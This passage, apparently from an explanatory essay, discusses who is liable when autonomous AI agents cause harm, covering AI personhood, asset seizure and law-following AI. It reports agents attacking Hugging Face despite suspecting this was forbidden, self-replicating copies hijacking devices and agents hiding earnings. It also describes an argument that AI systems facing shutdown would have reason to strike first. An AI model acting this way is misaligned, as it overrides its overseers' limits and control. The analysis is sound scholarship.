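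Mukherjee and Chang would apply a similar idea to sites where thousands of agents learn from one another. As with the trading programs in the Flash Crash, the resulting harm may be impossible to trace to one person's choices. But the company running the site chose to let the agents interact without moderation, and a court could ask whether that was careless.

These duties could stop a self-funding agent even if nobody found its owner. They would be much less effective against the copies that Zhou and Freeman describe, which would take over other people's devices and pay no one. Lawmakers could require manufacturers to make those devices more secure. That would be another rule for companies, so it could fit within the wide claim. It would limit the damage but wouldn't identify whoever had released the first copy.

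### An AI system with assets to seize

A court could also try to hold the AI system itself responsible. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" that had to make good the damage they caused. Its other suggestions included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. More than 150 experts objected to electronic personhood in an open letter the following year, and the European Commission never proposed such a law. By 2020 the Parliament wanted any reform to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

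Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take a more limited approach. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could owe damages without being conscious or having the right to vote. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and harms someone years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is hidden behind foreign companies. If the ship damages a harbour, a court can arrest it, sell it and pay the victim from the proceeds. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

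Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, reject this reading of the ship cases, although they think the law may have to treat some future AI systems as persons. In the 1828 American case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, nobody held the wine responsible. Such cases let a court decide what happens to property when its owner is absent or unknown. Personhood therefore seems unnecessary for Leibo and colleagues' purpose, because a court could seize an abandoned agent's wallet as property.

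Either way, the practical obstacle would be that officers can chain a ship to a dock but cannot spend cryptocurrency without the password. In 2020 the US government filed a case in which the named defendant was about 69,370 bitcoin linked to Silk Road, an online drug market. It could take the coins because the hacker who had stolen them agreed to give them up. If an agent's password were locked inside sealed hardware, no one could hand over its coins. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) adds that an AI system with the right to own property could create untraceable copies, have them collect its earnings and transfer the money in secret.

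Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against legal personhood in a 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*. They feared that owners would use it to avoid liability. Suppose an agent earns its owner $150,000 a year but has a 10% chance of causing $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000, so an owner who had to pay for it would not run the agent. If the agent is a separate legal person with $100,000 of its own and the owner owes nothing more, the owner's expected loss is only $10,000. The owner can then expect to gain $140,000 by running the agent, while most of any loss falls on the victim.

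Bryson and her co-authors point to the International Tin Council, a body that governments set up to support the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with huge debts, and because it was a separate legal person, English courts would not make the member states pay them. The three also doubt that punishment would mean anything to a machine. Fines deter a company because its managers and shareholders fear them, but taking money from an agent changes its behaviour only if somebody has built it to avoid losing money.

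Defenders have a fairly good answer to the first objection. Companies are also legal persons that protect their owners, and the law deals with this by requiring insurance in risky industries and sometimes making owners pay when they abuse that protection. Leibo and colleagues are mostly concerned with agents whose owner is missing, so there is no one to shield. But that could give some owners a reason to disappear. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* observes that a creator may hide its connection to an AI system to avoid liability. An owner would normally want to keep track of a profitable agent, but not of one that had caused more damage than it could ever earn.

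The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but these laws do not settle who should pay when an agent with no owner causes harm. They may also have a loophole. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could let software control a company that has no human members, though others dispute his reading.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend personhood for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first released in 2024, they consider future AI systems that pursue their own goals and could threaten humanity. Because people could switch such a system off at any time, it would have a reason to attack first, which would give people a reason to switch it off before it did.

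Suppose peace between humans and AI systems is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and leaves the other side with 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. If the resulting trade were worth another 2 to each side, peace would be worth 5 to each, more than the 4 from a surprise attack.

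The numbers are only illustrative, but they show a weakness in the proposal, since each side would still attack if it expected the other to, because 1 is better than 0. Trade helps only if both sides trust that the agreements will last, and the AI system would have to believe that human courts would rule against humans. The benefits of trade could also shrink if AI systems became able to do nearly everything without people. Salib and Goldstein are writing about systems far more independent than one that trims a cloud bill, and their proposal would do little to help the clinic.

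Under any of these versions of personhood, people would still have to bring the case, find the assets and carry out the judgment. The main practical advantage of personhood would be to give the victim a named defendant, which would be of limited use if the defendant could hide its money.

### Legal duties without legal rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, including Ramakrishnan, argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. This approach does not depend on seizing assets. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes out of loyalty to whoever controls them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, but an AI agent has no such fear. The danger would be especially great in government, where officials who wanted to break the law have usually needed other people's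 help.

They would also have the law place duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law, which would remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability. They expect developers to train and test agents to follow these duties, and do not expect punishment to deter the agents themselves.

The AI AGENT Act draft already uses similar language. It requires an agent to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" and not to benefit itself at its user's expense. But the provider must take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and the draft attributes a pattern of violations to the provider, so a company, not the agent, faces the penalty.

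The training would have to stop agents from doing things they suspect are forbidden. In the 2026 intrusions, some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they might not be allowed to attack Hugging Face and went ahead anyway. Even a dependable agent would need accurate facts, and Anthropic had given its models false ones.

Someone would also have to decide what the law requires. An agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use to a lawyer or a journalist, but one that accepted any plausible legal argument would be easy to talk into a crime. Laws also differ between countries, and some are unjust. O'Keefe and his co-authors would focus on a limited set of important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. This reduces the problem, but someone would still have to choose which laws to include.

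If training made an agent reliably obey the law, the agent would keep obeying it with nobody watching, even after its owner was gone and no lawsuit could restrain it. Its developer could also train it to stop working when no human had renewed its instructions. A government could require developers to provide both kinds of training before release, without addressing any law to the agent. The training would offer much less protection against someone who downloads a model and retrains it to ignore the law, and the police would still have to stop that person.
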